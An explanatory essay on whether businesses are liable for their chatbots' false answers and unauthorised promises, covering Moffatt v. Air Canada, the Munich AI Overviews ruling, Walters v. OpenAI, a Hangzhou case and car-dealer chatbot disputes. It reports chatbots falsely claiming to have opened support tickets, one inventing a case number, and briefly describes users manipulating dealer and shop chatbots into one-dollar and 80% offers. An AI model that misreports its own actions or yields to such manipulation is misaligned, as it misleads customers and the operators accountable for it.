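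The agent in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) seems to have given an ordinary wrong answer, probably based on the company's own email, though Mitchell treats it as a lie. The customer was careful and asked the company, but the check probably relied on the same faulty text. The company shut the agent down and sent a correction. Mitchell does not describe the agent using any tools, and it needed none to make this mistake.

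A chatbot that wrongly confirms something is genuine can also expose the user to criminals. Willison (2024), a software developer, described a man who had found a suspicious-looking phone number for Facebook support through Google. He asked Meta's AI chatbot in Facebook Messenger whether the number was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to scammers, and he fell for the scam. Without the chatbot's answer, his suspicion might have protected him.

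### Reports of things that never happened

A chatbot can also make false claims about its own actions, for instance that it has filed a complaint, opened a support ticket or passed a message to a colleague. An answer-only chatbot can't do any of these things, so any such claim it makes is false.

As with an invented birthday, the model is continuing a familiar pattern, since a sentence such as "I've passed this on to the team" often follows a complaint in exchanges between customers and support staff. When a chatbot has a ticketing tool, the program that opens the ticket can add the result to the context, and the model can report a real ticket number. Without the tool, the model has no result to report, but it can just as easily write that it has passed the complaint on.

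Training may make the problem worse. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the television station KIRO 7 that chatbots are built to satisfy users, not necessarily to tell the truth. A made-up ticket number counts as a success by that measure if it satisfies the user.

She was commenting on the case of Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator who had trouble getting paid by Facebook in the spring of 2026. He needed to change the name of his page to his legal name, and he spent days messaging Facebook's AI support agent. When he asked whether it was really escalating his request, it said yes, told him to expect a response from a human agent, and gave him a case number. He then asked whether it had invented the ticket. It replied "Yeah, kinda" and offered to try creating a real one.

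That reply is weak evidence of what happened. The model produced it in the same way as the earlier claim, and the question had already suggested the answer. KIRO 7's report also doesn't make clear whether the bot had a tool for opening tickets, and Meta did not respond to three requests for comment. Mitchell writes that the bot was unable to escalate, but gives no source. If the bot did have such a tool, it failed to use it, and the case would show only that a chatbot with tools can make the same false report.

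Either way, the user loses time. Someone who believes a complaint is on file stops looking for another way to make it, and a deadline can pass in the meantime. Fisk Bennett became suspicious and went to a television station and the state attorney general. His page got its new name about a month after he first dealt with the problem, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. A user who trusted the case number might still have been waiting for the human agent to write.

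## Is the operator liable for a wrong answer?

Someone who loses money through a chatbot's wrong answer can sometimes recover it from the operator, but few courts have ruled on this. A Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a customer. A German court barred Google from repeating false statements about two publishers, and an American court dismissed a radio host's lawsuit against OpenAI. None of the three decisions relied on a law written for AI.

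### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who "have already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they filled in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the airline's site. According to that page, the airline did not accept bereavement requests after the trip.

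Moffatt booked the outward flight that day and the return flight five days later, and applied for the refund on 17 November. An airline employee had also told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. No evidence suggests that the employee mentioned the rule against late claims. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page. The airline did not pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

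The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is mostly ordinary consumer law. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words rather than the airline's, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because a chatbot is part of the airline's website and the airline is responsible for everything on its website.

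Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month. The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology and would apply equally to a badly written FAQ page.

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when someone makes a false statement without reasonable care and another person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. A claimant has to prove five things.

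1. *The operator owed the claimant a duty of care.* Rivers derived the duty from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. A council that answers a resident's question has no such relationship, so a claim against a public body would need a different basis.
2. *The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.* The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot, and its representative had more or less conceded the point.
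3. *The operator made the statement negligently.* Rivers did not look into how Air Canada had tested or monitored the chatbot. He found a lack of reasonable care after noting that the airline could not explain why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of its website against another.
4. *The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.* Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The link inside the answer did not change this.
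5. *The reliance caused a loss.* Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the reduced fares before booking and pursued the refund persistently afterwards.

Operators should worry most about the third finding. If a contradiction between two pages and a lack of explanation are enough to show negligence, almost any operator whose chatbot misstates the operator's policy will be negligent. A higher court might well require more, such as evidence that a careful company would have caught the error.

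Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 for the tribunal's fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. They should have been $20 higher, because on the decision's own figures the tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outward flight would have cost $464.23, not $474.23.

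A small-claims tribunal's decision binds no other court, in Canada or elsewhere. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff (the airline's standard conditions) but did not give the tribunal a copy, so that argument failed for lack of proof. An operator that produced clear terms might do better. The tribunal also did not decide whether a chatbot's promise can bind the operator as a contract, and a court in Hangzhou has ruled that it cannot.

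Few cases exist because the sums are usually too small to be worth suing over. Moffatt spent more than a year recovering $650.88. Hardly anyone would do that for a needless £20 delivery fee, so operators will rarely be sued over small, common errors, even if they are liable.

### Google and the two publishers

A chatbot can also harm someone who has never used it. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot, asked to compare two brands of cot, falsely tells customers that one manufacturer has had a safety recall. The manufacturer can't claim negligent misrepresentation, because it never relied on the answer. It would have to sue under the law that protects reputation, which in English-speaking countries is mainly defamation.

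The most detailed ruling of this kind concerns Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice on what to do about it. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. The overview's first source was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

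The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Until then, German courts had treated search engines as indirect contributors to the content they link to, required to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court held instead that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them.

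One of the court's reasons was that the overview presented findings in its own words and under its own headings, beginning with that "Yes", whereas a list of links only shows where to look. The court gave more weight to the fact that the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could have discovered this by comparing the text with its sources, without contacting anyone. If Google were not responsible for the invented claims, nobody would be, because the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages for statements that those pages did not contain.

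Google relied on older rulings by Germany's highest civil court, which had protected search engines because people need them to find things on the internet. The Munich court replied that the links are enough for that and the overview is optional. Google's argument would be even weaker for a shop or a council, whose chatbot is also optional and usually answers under the operator's name from the operator's own documents.

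The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because it wasn't damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The court also refused to ban a sentence that appeared in neither overview. Readers might have inferred it themselves, but a court can't normally prohibit what readers infer.

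### How settled the German position is

The Munich ruling is an interim injunction. The court ordered Google to stop but awarded no compensation, and in such proceedings claimants only have to make their facts credible. The publishers did this largely with a sworn statement, which came from the association of German publishers and booksellers, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Google announced in June that it would appeal. According to Foo's Reuters report, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026), the company regards the case as about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general. No appeal decision appears to have been published so far.

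Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour over AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes. The Decoder, in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, describes this as the opposite conclusion and expects Google to cite it. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the two rulings in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) and finds them easier to reconcile. The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the court had to decide whether Google was using the perfume names to advertise its own goods. The Berlin overviews also stayed close to the search results, with a link for each statement, while the Munich text had gone beyond its sources.

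The law firm's reading seems the better one, at least for operators. Under it, they would face less legal risk if their chatbot kept to its retrieved documents than if it added to them. Another firm, Grünecker, is more sympathetic to the Berlin court's view. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) questions whether putting information into natural language should automatically make it the company's own statement, given that search engines have long ranked and arranged information by machine.

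Vetrugno points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that other German courts have leaned towards the Munich court's position. A Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025. A court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that case may be the first to give Germany an authoritative answer.

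The Munich court considered that an operator might have to check a statement only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. It rejected the idea that, after a complaint, the operator can ignore anything short of an obvious violation. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for a small operator, since it suggests that someone should read complaints about the chatbot and compare the disputed answer with its sources. Google first replied that the complaint had gone to the wrong address, which did not help its defence.

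### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious. The ABA Journal reports that he confirmed it was false within about an hour and a half and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

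The case failed on three separate grounds, which Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out with long extracts from the order. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings. One of them, directly below the box where users type, read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to OpenAI's court filing, hosted by Law360. ChatGPT had also replied that it could not open the link Riehl gave it and that it had no information about the period in which the lawsuit began. An account from the AEI, an American think tank, shows that the judge relied on these replies as well as the general warnings.

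The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the model would hallucinate. The judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to meet the stricter test of actual malice, which requires that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters did not contest the testimony of OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations.

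The third ground was that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damage.

Goldman thinks Walters should never have brought the case, and that it gives only limited insight into when developers might be liable. The law firm Benesch nevertheless calls it the most developed American decision to date. Benesch also lists a claim filed in Delaware in October 2025 over a Google chatbot's false accusations about sexual assault and criminal records. If readers believed those accusations, a court would find it much harder to rely on the first ground of *Walters*.

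The second ground conflicts with the Munich judgment less than it seems to. German law requires only that the defendant caused the violation for an injunction, not that it was at fault. And because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that most of the factual ones were true. Walters, by contrast, had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. A claimant could therefore lose a damages case in Georgia and still win an injunction in Munich on the same facts.

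### When a warning protects the operator

Many chatbots display a warning that their answers may be wrong. Such warnings helped OpenAI win its case, but Google lost in Munich after making much the same argument, that everybody knows not to trust AI blindly.

Whether a warning protects the operator depends on its effect on the reader. In defamation, it may stop the reader from believing the false statement, and in negligent misrepresentation, it may make relying on the statement unreasonable. Riehl, the journalist in Walters, had read the warnings and admitted that he did not believe the output. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), gives both that admission and the disclaimers as reasons for the result. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) also notes how much weight the court put on Riehl's familiarity with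 ChatGPT, although she expects that clear warnings could matter in English courts too. The same warnings might protect an operator less if the reader were a pensioner using a chatbot for the first time.

The Munich court (LG München I) considered Google's users in general, not one sceptical journalist, and compared them to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts have long held publishers liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The Munich court similarly held that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. Against Google's defence, the judges also noted that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if users really had to open every link to check it.

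The wording also mattered. Google labelled the text as an AI overview and offered more information behind a three-dot menu, but the court found no indication in the overview that its content might be unreliable. An operator with a plain, visible warning therefore has some room to defend itself, though perhaps not much, because the court's point about further research would still apply. OpenAI had a plain warning and, more usefully, two replies in the same conversation about what ChatGPT could not do. A statement such as "I can't open that link" gives the reader a reason to doubt a particular answer, which a general warning doesn't do because it applies equally to every answer.

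Air Canada's position was different again, because its chatbot was describing the airline's own rules. Readers can check a claim about a lawsuit in the court file, but only the airline could settle what its refund policy was. The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot. A general warning such as "answers may contain errors" would have left Moffatt with two official statements and no way to tell which was wrong. A warning such as "if this answer differs from our bereavement page, the page applies" would have supplied the reason Rivers found missing for trusting the page over the chatbot. An airline that put that sentence next to the answer would have a much better case that relying on the answer was unreasonable, although no court has tested this.

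Even a well-worded disclaimer can protect the operator less in some settings than in others. An article on the legal site Mondaq contrasts a public chatbot that gives office hours with one inside a customer's account that addresses the customer by name and states a payment deadline. A general warning protects the company less in the second case, particularly if the chatbot answers without qualification and the company makes its staff hard to reach.

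A warning protects an operator best when readers see it, when it is specific enough to make them doubt the answer they were given, and when they have a better source to check. Business owners using New York's chatbot had such a source, but users of Cursor's support bot did not.

Readers also don't always do what courts expect of them. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites studies finding that users almost never click on the sources in AI Overviews. If the same is true of a shop's chatbot, a warning that satisfies a court may not prevent many losses, but mostly shift them from the operator to the customer.

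### What the statutes add

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the argument that Air Canada seemed to be making. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute would not have barred OpenAI's defence in *Walters*, because the company argued that it had been careful and that nobody had believed the output, not that ChatGPT had acted on its own.

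Under a narrower rule in Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. Neither state makes an operator liable for every wrong answer. A claimant in California still has to prove the rest of the case, and in Utah the statement must still violate a consumer protection law.

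Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious from the circumstances. The duty falls on the "provider" of the AI system, which under the Act can include a company that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name. The rule is meant for cases like the email signed "Sam" that Cursor's users received from a bot. But knowing that Sam was a machine would not have told them that the device limit was invented. The Act also does little for people who have already been harmed. According to LG München I, it lets them complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any claims they have under other laws.

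The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could matter more, though only in a small group of cases. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's overpaid fare or a missed benefit payment. It does cover the kind of harm suffered by the customer on warfarin who bleeds after a pharmacy chatbot approves ibuprofen, but the customer would still have to prove the defect and the link.

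That customer would face another obstacle, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021, finding that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader was hurt.

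A chatbot's answer looks much like the horseradish column, since both are text that someone reads and acts on. But one could argue that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas a chatbot's software is meant to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction of the product. That argument seems reasonable for a chatbot sold to give health advice and weaker for one that repeats an operator's outdated document word for word. The new directive does not apply yet, so no court can have settled the point under it.

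### Notices that nobody passes on

An operator can also get into legal trouble even when everything its chatbot says is true. Customers sometimes type things that have legal effect, such as "I dispute this transaction", "I revoke authorization" or a request for a disability accommodation. An answer-only chatbot can explain how disputes work, but it cannot forward the message to the people who handle them. Mondaq describes such replies as given "politely, accurately, and uselessly", and notes that no hallucination metric would detect the problem.

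Whether the message counts depends on the law that governs it, and two American banking rules can give very different answers. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer can report an error orally or in writing, provided the report identifies the customer and the account and explains what seems to be wrong. The bank may ask for written confirmation of an oral report within ten business days, but the oral report already starts the procedure. A message to the bank's chatbot might therefore start it too, depending on the channel and on what the bank has told its customers about reporting errors. If it does, the bank must investigate a report that none of its staff has seen.

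Regulation Z covers billing errors on credit accounts and is stricter with the customer. The customer's notice generally has to be in writing, and it has to reach the lender's designated address within 60 days of the first statement containing the error. A message to the lender's own chatbot probably doesn't meet these requirements.

Suppose the lender sends that statement on 1 March. On 20 March the customer tells the chatbot that one of the charges is not theirs, and it replies that a dispute is now open. The 60 days end on 30 April. On 10 May the customer asks for an update and learns that no dispute exists and the deadline has passed. They may still have a claim over the chatbot's false answer, much as Moffatt did, but they would have to argue for it, whereas a letter in March would have secured the formal procedure automatically.

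In a June 2023 paper, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed missed disputes and poor access to human staff among the recurring problems with banks' chatbots. It said the paper created no new obligations. Missed disputes are one of the few risks that increase when a chatbot has no tools, because it cannot open a ticket. Unless the chatbot recognises a dispute and tells the customer where to send it, the message stays in the chat log, where it may later serve as evidence that the customer gave notice in time.

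## Is the operator bound by a chatbot's promise?

Air Canada had to pay because its chatbot misdescribed an existing refund rule. A chatbot can also make an offer, such as 40% off a sofa, that appears in none of the operator's policies. If the operator breaks that promise, the customer's natural claim is for breach of contract.

The two claims can be worth very different amounts. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a £1,000 sofa for £600. The customer accepts, hires a van for £50 and arrives to find that the shop won't sell at that price. If the message bound the shop, the customer can claim £400 in damages for the lost bargain, assuming the same sofa costs £1,000 elsewhere. If the message was only misleading, the law tries to put the customer back where they would have been without it, so they get the £50 they spent on the van.

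In *Moffatt* the two approaches would have given much the same result. The reduced fare existed, and Moffatt could have asked for it before the flight, so the wrong answer cost him roughly the value of the discount. When a chatbot invents a discount, the customer usually loses little by believing it, and the dispute is almost entirely about whether the operator must honor it.

The wording of an answer doesn't always show whether it describes a rule or makes a commitment. A customer could read "You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days" either way. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a statement can mislead a customer even if it doesn't change the terms of a contract. A customer in doubt would probably claim both that the operator broke a contract and that the answer was misleading.

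### What a contract claim requires

In England, most of Canada and the United States, a contract starts with an offer, a proposal definite enough that the other side only has to agree. The law normally treats a price tag in a shop as an invitation to customers to make their own offer, which the shop can refuse. Many online shops' terms likewise make the customer's order the offer, which the shop accepts by confirming the order or dispatching the goods. A chatbot's message can be more definite than a price tag, because it may promise a particular item to a particular person at a particular price.

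The other side has to accept the offer as it stands. A customer who asks for a better price has made a counteroffer, which ends the original offer. The business can also withdraw its offer before the customer accepts. Each side also has to give something in return for what it gets, although courts don't normally ask whether the price is fair.

Both sides must intend to be bound, but courts judge intent by how a reasonable person would have understood the messages, not by what either side privately wanted. This helps the customer, because managers usually learn of a chatbot's offer only afterwards and could otherwise escape every such offer by pointing out that nobody at the company had meant it.

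The customer may also have to show that the chatbot had authority to make the offer on the business's behalf. A chatbot whose instructions forbid discounts has no actual authority to grant one, because actual authority covers only what the business has permitted. It may still have apparent authority, which covers what the business has led customers to believe its representative may do. Hinojosa suggests in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a chatbot can acquire apparent authority through the company's branding, an official customer-service role and assurances in the conversation.

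Apparent authority normally has to come from the business's own conduct, and a representative can't create it by claiming to have it. A chatbot's statement that it is authorised to give 40% off therefore proves little. The customer has a better argument if the shop invited people to ask the chatbot for a quote.

Courts developed these rules for human representatives, and a chatbot is not a person. A court could avoid the difficulty by treating the chatbot's messages as the operator's own, like the prices on the operator's website. Legislation sometimes helps. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, for example, allows a contract to form between a person and a computer program that responds without human review.

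Even if the customer wins on all these points, the business has a defence if the customer knew, or should have known, that the offer contained a mistake. Countries differ on whether "should have known" is enough. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per skin. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer would have got them for a third of the intended price. The court did not hold the seller to the offer because a buyer in that trade must have noticed the mistake. The defence covers slips of this kind but not bad bargains, and it is harder to use when the price is believable.

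### A one-dollar Tahoe

No court decided any of the three disputes below, so how these rules would apply to them is arguable. In the first, in December 2023, Chris Bakke got the ChatGPT-based assistant on a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The assistant added that the offer was legally binding and that nobody could withdraw it. According to The Decoder, Bakke had supplied those words himself and asked the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said.

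A contract claim by Bakke would almost certainly have failed. A price of one dollar can be enough for a valid contract, but nobody shopping for a Tahoe believes it costs a dollar, so the dealer would have had an easy defence of mistake. The words "legally binding" wouldn't have helped Bakke, because a reasonable person who has just told a machine what to say doesn't take its reply for the dealer's decision. The dealership added a safeguard, another user got around it, and the chat went offline.

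Another customer's deal with the same chatbot is a harder case. Colin Fraser negotiated the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a luxury resort. Without the resort, the discount of about 7% is ordinary for a car, and nobody could have told from the price alone that something was wrong. But Fraser had posed as a manager of the dealership and told the chatbot what to offer, so he knew that the dealer had not approved the deal.

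### 80% off an order of more than £8,000

The second dispute comes from a single unverified account. In February 2026, the owner of a small UK business asked a Reddit legal forum for advice about a customer who had obtained an 80% discount from the shop's chatbot.

The owner had used the chatbot to answer questions overnight for more than six months without trouble. This customer chatted with it for about an hour, moving from percentages in general to discounts on an imaginary order. The chatbot produced a code for 25% off and eventually one for 80%. According to Hinojosa, the shop's system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid.

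The customer would have had a better claim than Bakke, though probably still a losing one. Shops often hand out discount codes, and 80% is unusual but not unheard of in a clearance sale. If the chatbot had volunteered the code in its first reply, the customer could reasonably have believed that the shop had approved it. That belief is much less reasonable after the customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot. The rejection at the checkout hurts the claim even more, because it was a plain sign that the shop did not recognise the discount.

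The order may also have been only an offer from the customer, which the owner was free to refuse. But a court might ask whether the shop accepted that offer by taking the deposit. The answer would depend on the shop's terms, which aren't clear from the owner's account.

A lot of money depends on whether there was a contract. The owner said the order was for more than £8,000. If that was the full price, an enforceable discount would have saved the customer at least £6,400. Once the deposit was returned, the customer had lost almost nothing by believing the chatbot.

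Both the Chevrolet assistant and the UK chatbot seem to have been answer-only, which gave their operators a chance to refuse. The UK chatbot could write a discount code but could not register it in the shop's system. If it had had a tool for creating working codes, the checkout would have accepted the discount, and the owner might not have noticed until after the shop had confirmed the sale. Even when a chatbot has no such tool, its operator can't count on having time to refuse. If the chatbot's message is a valid offer, a customer can accept it with a two-word reply before the operator sees it.

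### BMW Toronto's "Quinn"

Nobody tricked the chatbot in the third dispute. Zack Giacomelli's 2021 BMW X3 needed expensive repairs, and in June 2026 he asked the dealership BMW Toronto whether it would buy the car back. He received text messages from "Quinn", a chatbot he took for an employee, which offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, which relays a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC.

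Giacomelli asked for a higher amount, which Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports as C$28,500 and The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports as C$28,000. Quinn answered that the amount seemed reasonable, that "the team" would consider it, and that they should "lock in today at 3:30". Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned, withdrew the offer and proposed C$20,000.

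The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that the chatbot was only supposed to pass on offers made by people. Because of an employee's miscommunication, it had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealership was willing to pay. After CBC got in touch, the dealership reinstated the original offer.

The UCDA, an association of Ontario car dealers, argues in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* that there was never a contract (OMVIC regulates car dealers in the province). It says that Giacomelli's request for more money was a counteroffer, which ended the original offer, and that the salesperson withdrew the original offer before he could accept it anyway. It adds that Ontario law required a signed written contract and that the chatbot was not registered as a salesperson. But a lawyer consulted by CBC thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe he had an agreement, because the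 chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in".

The association has an interest in the answer, but its point about the counteroffer is standard contract law. Giacomelli normally could not have fallen back on the first offer if the dealership refused his higher figure, although Jalopnik assumes he could. He would have to argue that "lock in today" either accepted his figure or renewed the first offer. Acceptance is hard to argue because the chatbot had just referred his figure to the team. Renewal is possible, but a few words in a text message are weak evidence for it.

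But Giacomelli had a much stronger case on authority and mistake than either Bakke or the UK customer. The dealership used Quinn to pass on real offers, so a customer had good reason to treat its figures as the dealership's own. The price was about 36% higher than the dealership intended, which is a lot but not absurd for a used car. It also matched his loan, so a seller could easily think the dealer had chosen it to keep the deal simple. If he had replied "I accept" before the phone call, the missing signature might have been the dealership's best defence.

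Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) notes that Quinn also booked the appointment, so it was not strictly answer-only. The booking did not cause the mistake, and a chatbot without a calendar could have sent the same offer. But the booking made the offer look more serious, and CBC's lawyer relied on the booking.

A claim for misrepresentation would have done little for Giacomelli, because he still had his car and had apparently spent nothing in reliance on the offer. He got the extra C$7,162.79 because of publicity. UCDA thinks the dealership had good legal defences and paid to repair its image, a decision UCDA finds hard to fault. Operators can therefore end up paying for promises that a court might not have enforced, at least when the customer is sympathetic and a journalist contacts them.

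### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A court in China has ruled on a chatbot's promise. On 29 June 2025, a man used a general-purpose AI app to ask about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that does not exist. When he told it that this was wrong, the app insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information turned out to be false. After he supplied details from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

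The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The dismissal must date from December 2025 or earlier, because CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an English summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the court announced on 29 December that the judgment was in force. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, when news of the ruling spread. The full judgment was not public when King & Wood Mallesons wrote in February.

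The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. An AI is not a person in Chinese law, so it can't make a promise of its own or act as anybody's agent, representative or messenger. The developer had not used the model as a tool to decide on or communicate such a promise. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave the user enough reason to rely on randomly generated text of this kind. And there was no evidence that the developer had ever shown that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

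The first of these reasons would apply to any chatbot. The other three depend on the facts and could turn out differently for a shop. A retailer might instruct its chatbot to offer a 10% discount to anyone who hesitates over a purchase. The chatbot is still not a person, but the retailer has used it to communicate an offer the retailer wanted to make. That offer might well be binding, even on the Hangzhou court's reasoning.

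The user also claimed that the false information had harmed him. He wanted the court to hold the developer responsible even if it had done nothing wrong, as a manufacturer can be for a defective product. The court decided that the app was a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. It reasoned that such an app has no single specific purpose or workable quality standard, that its output is not usually very dangerous, and that the developer can't sufficiently predict or control that output. The court also reasoned that stricter liability could hold back the industry.

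The court considered three duties in deciding whether the developer was at fault. A developer has a strict duty to check for content that the law prohibits. For accuracy, it only has to take the measures that are usual in the industry, and this developer had used retrieval among other techniques. A developer also has to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them again at the right moment when serious interests are at stake. The app displayed notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, which the court considered sufficient.

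The user also produced no evidence of a loss, although he argued that he had missed a chance to apply to the university and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his rights. The court found that the false information had not really influenced his decisions about where to apply.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, expects the ruling to be a useful reference for other courts. It doesn't bind them, since Chinese courts generally don't have to follow each other's decisions. CTILS adds that the court would expect more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. It also considers it an open question what a developer owes to users who suffer real harm, especially children or people in poor mental health.

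### Why Moffatt won and the Hangzhou user lost

The two decisions are less opposed than they look, because Moffatt asked only for the money lost through a false description, while the Hangzhou user also relied on a promise.

Only the second part of the Hangzhou case, about false information, is directly comparable with *Moffatt*. Both tribunals required fault, a loss and a link between the false statement and the loss. Moffatt had bought two expensive tickets and could show their cost, while the Hangzhou user had disputed the app's answer during the conversation and could show no loss. The lack of a loss would probably have been enough to defeat his claim in British Columbia too.

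The two chatbots also answered questions about different subjects. Air Canada's described the airline's own refund rule, so the airline could have checked the answer against a single page. The app in Hangzhou answered a question about a university that its operator did not run. CTILS reports that the court considered it technically unrealistic for a general-purpose app to verify its answers on every subject. A shop or a council would find it harder to use that argument, because its chatbot covers a narrow subject that the organisation knows better than anyone.

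The rulings differ partly because the Hangzhou developer showed the court its warnings and technical safeguards, while Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about its chatbot. The Hangzhou court also accepted that a careful company's chatbot can make mistakes, while Rivers's finding of negligence makes less allowance for such mistakes.

The law on promises differs between Canada and China, though perhaps not enough to have changed the outcome for the Hangzhou user. A Canadian court could not easily adopt the argument that an AI lacks legal personality, at least in a province such as Ontario, where a contract can form through a computer program. But Canadian law normally requires each side to give something in return. The Hangzhou user had only continued an argument with the app, so he had given nothing for the promise of 100,000 yuan.

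Both decisions would also hold the operator responsible in some cases. The Hangzhou ruling doesn't excuse a developer that omits warnings or ignores usual safeguards, and Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes it as requiring plaintiffs to show fault and harm, not as granting immunity. A Chinese airline whose chatbot misled a paying passenger about its own fares could still be found liable.

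### Should a business stand behind its chatbot's offers?

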